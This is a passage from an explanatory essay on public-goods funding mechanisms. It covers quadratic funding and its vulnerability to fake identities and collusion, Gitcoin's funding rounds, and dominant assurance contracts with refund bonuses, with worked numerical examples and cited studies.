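In practice, sponsors usually fix the matching fund beforehand and scale all the subsidies to fit, so people who support different projects compete for it. Suppose the fund has €1,000, a clinic gets 100 gifts of €1, and a park gets 25 gifts of €4. The unscaled subsidies are €9,900 and €2,400, so the clinic receives €805 of the fund and the park €195. If another 100 people give €1 each to the clinic, their €100 moves €138 of matching money from the park to the clinic, which then receives €943 while the park receives €57.

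### Fraud, collusion and friendship

Because the subsidy grows with the number of contributors, people can profit by inventing contributors. Suppose α is 0.1 and someone gives €20, split equally among 20 false names, to a project that is really her own bank account. The quadratic part of the formula returns 0.1 × 20² = €40, and the plain part returns another €18. Buterin and colleagues count only the €40 and conclude that fraud is profitable only with more than 1/α identities, which here is ten. With the €18 included, two identities are enough to profit. The scheme therefore can't work without reliable identity checks.

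Real people can do the same thing if they trust one another. Suppose 100 people each give $1,000 to a sham project and share what it receives. The project gets $1.09 million, so each person profits by $9,900. A member who secretly gives nothing but still takes her share makes $10,692. Buterin and colleagues use a similar example to argue that many cartels would fall apart unless members can see who paid and punish those who didn't.

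*Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) proves that quadratic funding also spends too much on a project when contributors are honest, if some of them value what it does for others. The formula already corrects for people ignoring benefits to others, so any such benefits they do consider are counted twice. Suppose each household on the street counts a tenth of every other household's benefit as its own. Under ordinary voluntary giving, that would help a little, raising the light from 1 hour to 1.9. Under quadratic funding, it raises the light from the efficient 10 hours to 19, at the sponsor's expense.

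When the matching fund is fixed, the excess leaves less money for other people's projects. In an example from Miller and colleagues, two people benefit from one project and one person benefits from another. If enough outsiders give to the second project for that one person's sake, that project receives almost the entire fund.

### What happened on Gitcoin

Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software and other public projects, adopted quadratic funding soon after it was proposed. Companies, software foundations and non-profits supply the matching money. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who helped manage Gitcoin's funding rounds. Six said the formula favoured the most popular projects, and several called it a popularity contest. Project teams could attract more matching money by advertising to their friends than by doing better work.

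Miller and colleagues therefore designed a replacement formula that rewards agreement between groups. It compares the contributors in two groups at a time and adds to a project's subsidy only if each group has supporters of the project who don't belong to the other. Gitcoin had little information about its users, so it treated everyone who gave to the same project as a group. Between late 2023 and the study, 32 of 38 rounds used the new formula or a blend of the old and new ones, and these rounds paid out about $4 million of the $4.5 million in matching money.

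All eight volunteers thought the new formula divided the money better. But four worried it gave people less reason to take part, because a gift no longer always increased a project's match. Under the published formula, someone who supports only one project adds nothing to its match. Everyone who gives to a project belongs to that project's group, so someone who gives only to that project can never be paired with a supporter from outside the group.

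This happened to a software project called Recon in the GG24 round in October 2025. Its co-founder complained that it ranked fifth by donations but only 28th by matching money. The organisers replied, in the discussion of Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025), that only nine of the gifts, worth about $150 in total, had passed the eligibility checks. Four of those nine came from people who had supported no other project. The larger of the round's two parts also capped each project's match at $10,000. Ten projects reached the cap, so another gift to any of them could not increase its match.

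Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective* compares that round with the two before it.

| Round | Matching money | Gifts | Contributors | Projects | Matching money per $1 given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GG22, late 2024 | $1,518,000 | $294,972 | 28,190 | 496 | $5.15 |
| GG23, April 2025 | $600,000 | $95,278 | 9,991 | 235 | $6.30 |
| GG24, October 2025 | $300,000 | $36,657 | 1,286 | 64 | $8.18 |

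The average match became more generous from round to round, but gifts and the number of contributors fell sharply. An earlier round on Giveth, the platform that ran the GG24 rounds for Gitcoin, raised $53,762 with only $100,000 of matching money. Gitcoin also cut the number of projects and moved to a new platform, and it mentions donation fatigue, so these figures don't show that matching fails. None of the rounds had a comparison group without a match, so nobody knows how much people would have given without one. Clochard and colleagues don't answer this question, because they left out matches that aren't a fixed amount per dollar.

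Sponsors may prefer to let others pay for the matching fund. For all of GG24, which included more than these two rounds, Gitcoin put in $1.175 million and outside partners about $632,500. A Tor Project campaign asks the public to pay into a fund that the quadratic formula will divide among ten projects. Contributors to that fund get no match on their own money and let others decide where it goes. The timing of sponsors' money also matters. A 2026 round for Ethereum security had a record fund of 637 ether, the network's currency, according to EtherWorld's *Ethereum Security QF Round Closes With Record 637 ETH Matching Pool* (2026). But the trading firm Wintermute's $200,000 came at the last minute, too late to persuade many people to give.

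### Refunds if the target is missed

In an *assurance contract*, which needs no sponsor, people pledge money to a project with a fixed cost and pay only if the pledges reach a target. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) illustrates the benefit with the example of a town that must build a dike before a flood, where a dike that is too low is useless.

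| | Too few others help | Enough others help |
|---|---|---|
| She helps | −100 | 900 |
| She stays at home | 0 | 950 |

She has two reasons to stay at home. If too few others help, she wastes her effort, and if enough do, she can enjoy the dike without working. A promise to start only when enough people have turned up changes the −100 to 0 but leaves the 950 unchanged. It therefore reassures people who are willing to do their part, but doesn't bring in free riders.

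The mayor can deal with free riders by announcing that work will start only if everyone helps. Staying at home then always yields 0. It is now an equilibrium for everyone to help, but also for nobody to help, because one person's offer makes no difference when others have refused. With 25 people, the game has more than 33 million equilibria, and the town builds the dike in only one of them. If agreeing to help takes even a small effort, such as a walk to the town hall, anyone who expects someone else to refuse will stay at home.

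### Paying people when the project fails

Under Tabarrok's *dominant assurance contract*, people who pledged get a bonus if the project fails. Suppose a project costs €100 and is worth €15 to each of ten people. An entrepreneur will go ahead if all ten pledge €10 each. Otherwise the entrepreneur collects nothing and pays €2 to everyone who pledged.

| | All nine others pledge | At least one other refuses |
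|---|---|---|
| She pledges | €5 | €2 |
| She refuses | €0 | €0 |

Pledging is better whatever the others do, which makes it a *dominant strategy*. All ten therefore pledge, the project goes ahead, and the entrepreneur never pays a bonus. The contributors cover the whole cost. The entrepreneur bears the risk that somebody will refuse, and can charge for doing so. Any price below €15 would attract everyone, so a monopolist could keep nearly all of the €50 gain. Tabarrok expects competition between entrepreneurs to push the price down towards €10.

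The dominance depends on needing all ten. Suppose the project costs €90 and nine pledges are enough.

| | All nine others pledge | Eight others pledge | Fewer than eight others pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| She pledges | €5 | €5 | €2 |
| She refuses | €15 | €0 | €0 |

If nine people have pledged, the tenth does better to refuse and get the project for free. The remaining equilibria in which people make definite choices all have nine people pledging and one free rider. The project goes ahead, but the ten have to agree on who the free rider will be. If they can't, and each pledges with the same probability, that probability is 86% and the project succeeds 59% of the time, compared with at most 43% without the bonus. The bonus costs the entrepreneur an average of about €6 per attempt.

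Requiring everyone to pledge is rarely practical, because a single person who doesn't want the project can stop it and leave the entrepreneur owing €18. People must also believe the entrepreneur's promise not to try again. If Anna refuses to pledge towards the €100 project, the other nine would still gain by paying €11.11 each. If the entrepreneur then offered them that deal, Anna would get a project worth €15 to her for nothing, whereas pledging would have left her with a net gain of €5. She will therefore refuse to pledge if she expects a second offer.

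Buterin and colleagues object that the argument works only for projects with a sharp threshold. If nine hours of light are nearly as good as ten, there is no natural funding target. An entrepreneur could still announce "ten hours or nothing", but would then have to turn down the money if pledges covered only nine.

### When nobody knows what the project is worth to others

Tabarrok also examines a group in which each person privately knows how much she values the project, while the entrepreneur knows only the distribution of these values. Tabarrok finds that the entrepreneur's profit depends entirely on the probability that exactly the required number of people accept. In that case, the project would fail if any of them declined, so each is in effect buying it for herself.

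If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the most profitable contract requires about half the group to accept, and the project fails half the time because too few do, even if it costs nothing to produce. If values are bunched closely together, the entrepreneur can require almost everyone to accept at a price that suits nearly all of them, and the contract seldom fails.

Under Tabarrok's formula, expected profit in the evenly spread case grows with the square root of the group's size, not in proportion to it as he says, because an exact hit becomes less likely as the group grows. With 100 people, the project is worth about 50 in total and the entrepreneur can expect to keep about 2 after paying bonuses. With 10,000 people, it is worth about 5,000 and the entrepreneur can expect to keep about 20, so the share of the value that can go towards costs falls from 4% to 0.4%. This fits Mailath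 and Postlewaite's result that no mechanism can overcome the problem of private values in a large group when anyone may refuse to take part. Tabarrok's claim in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) that "the public good problem is solved" therefore holds only if the entrepreneur knows roughly what the project is worth to each person.

### Tests of refund bonuses

Crowdfunding campaigns let people choose how much to pledge, so a fixed bonus would encourage many tiny pledges. Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, make the bonus proportional to the pledge instead. They show that in equilibrium the project always goes ahead, as long as the total bonuses don't exceed the project's net value.

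The €100 project shows why. Suppose the bonus is 20% of each pledge. While the total is well short of €100, anyone can increase her bonus by pledging more, so pledges rise until they are just below the target. The ten people would then share €20 in bonuses if the campaign failed, but gain €50 in total if it succeeded. At least one of them would therefore gain more from success than from her bonus, and she adds the missing cent. With a 60% bonus, they would share about €60 by stopping just short, which is more than the €50 they would gain from success, so the campaign could fail.

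Cason and Zubrickas tested the idea in an experiment and found that bonuses increased the provision of public projects. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, then compared several fixed and proportional bonuses, including some for early pledges. Many people contribute only if they see others contributing, so early pledges can attract later ones. Early bonuses nearly doubled the success rate of campaigns. They cost very little and paid for themselves even after counting the bonuses on failed campaigns, so an organiser could afford them without a sponsor.

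Bonuses may also show which projects are good. Suppose an organiser promises to pay €1,000 in bonuses if the campaign fails. The promise costs €100 on average if the chance of failure is 10%, and €600 if it is 60%. Organisers of strong projects are therefore more willing to make the promise. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas develop this argument in *Signaling Quality* (2025) and test it in another experiment.

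Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, where the experimenter decides what the project is worth to each participant, which removes much of the uncertainty that makes these contracts hard to design. Li, Liu and Swallow (2018) added a pilot field experiment to their laboratory work, using similar payments to raise money for farmers who manage their land in ways that benefit the public. In August 2026, Tabarrok's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) still relied on laboratory experiments for its claim that refund bonuses work.

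### Offers that depend on one another

Contributors can also match one another without a sponsor or an entrepreneur. Suppose Anna promises to give as much as Bruno does for their courtyard garden, where each euro spent is worth 60 cents to each of them. Each euro Bruno gives then adds two euros to the garden's funding, which is worth €1.20 to him, so he gives his whole €100. Anna matches it, and each of them gets a garden worth €120 to them for €100, a gain of €20.

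If both promise "I'll give whatever you give", the amount is unclear, because the promises are consistent with both giving €100, both giving €40 or both giving nothing. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Expressive Negotiation over Donations to Charities* (2004), point out that ordinary matching offers become circular in this way whenever several people make them at once. Such offers also can't easily accommodate a donor who values several charities differently. She might be willing to give €1 to a hospital for every €2 that others give it, and €1 to a museum for every €10, but no more than €50 in total.

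Their solution is a clearing house that collects everyone's conditional offers and finds payments that satisfy them all. They returned to the idea in *Expressive markets for donating to charities* (2011). For Anna and Bruno, it could choose the largest payments that both promises allow, €100 each. With unrestricted offers, no fast method can guarantee even a rough approximation unless P = NP. The calculation becomes manageable if each donor's willingness to give tapers off smoothly as the amounts grow.

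The clearing house depends on the offers donors submit, and a donor may offer less than he is willing to give. If Bruno expects Anna to offer two euros for each of his, he has no reason to offer to match her one for one, even if he would accept those terms. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that when donors can misstate how much they care, no clearing house of this kind can guarantee an efficient result, even with a single charity.
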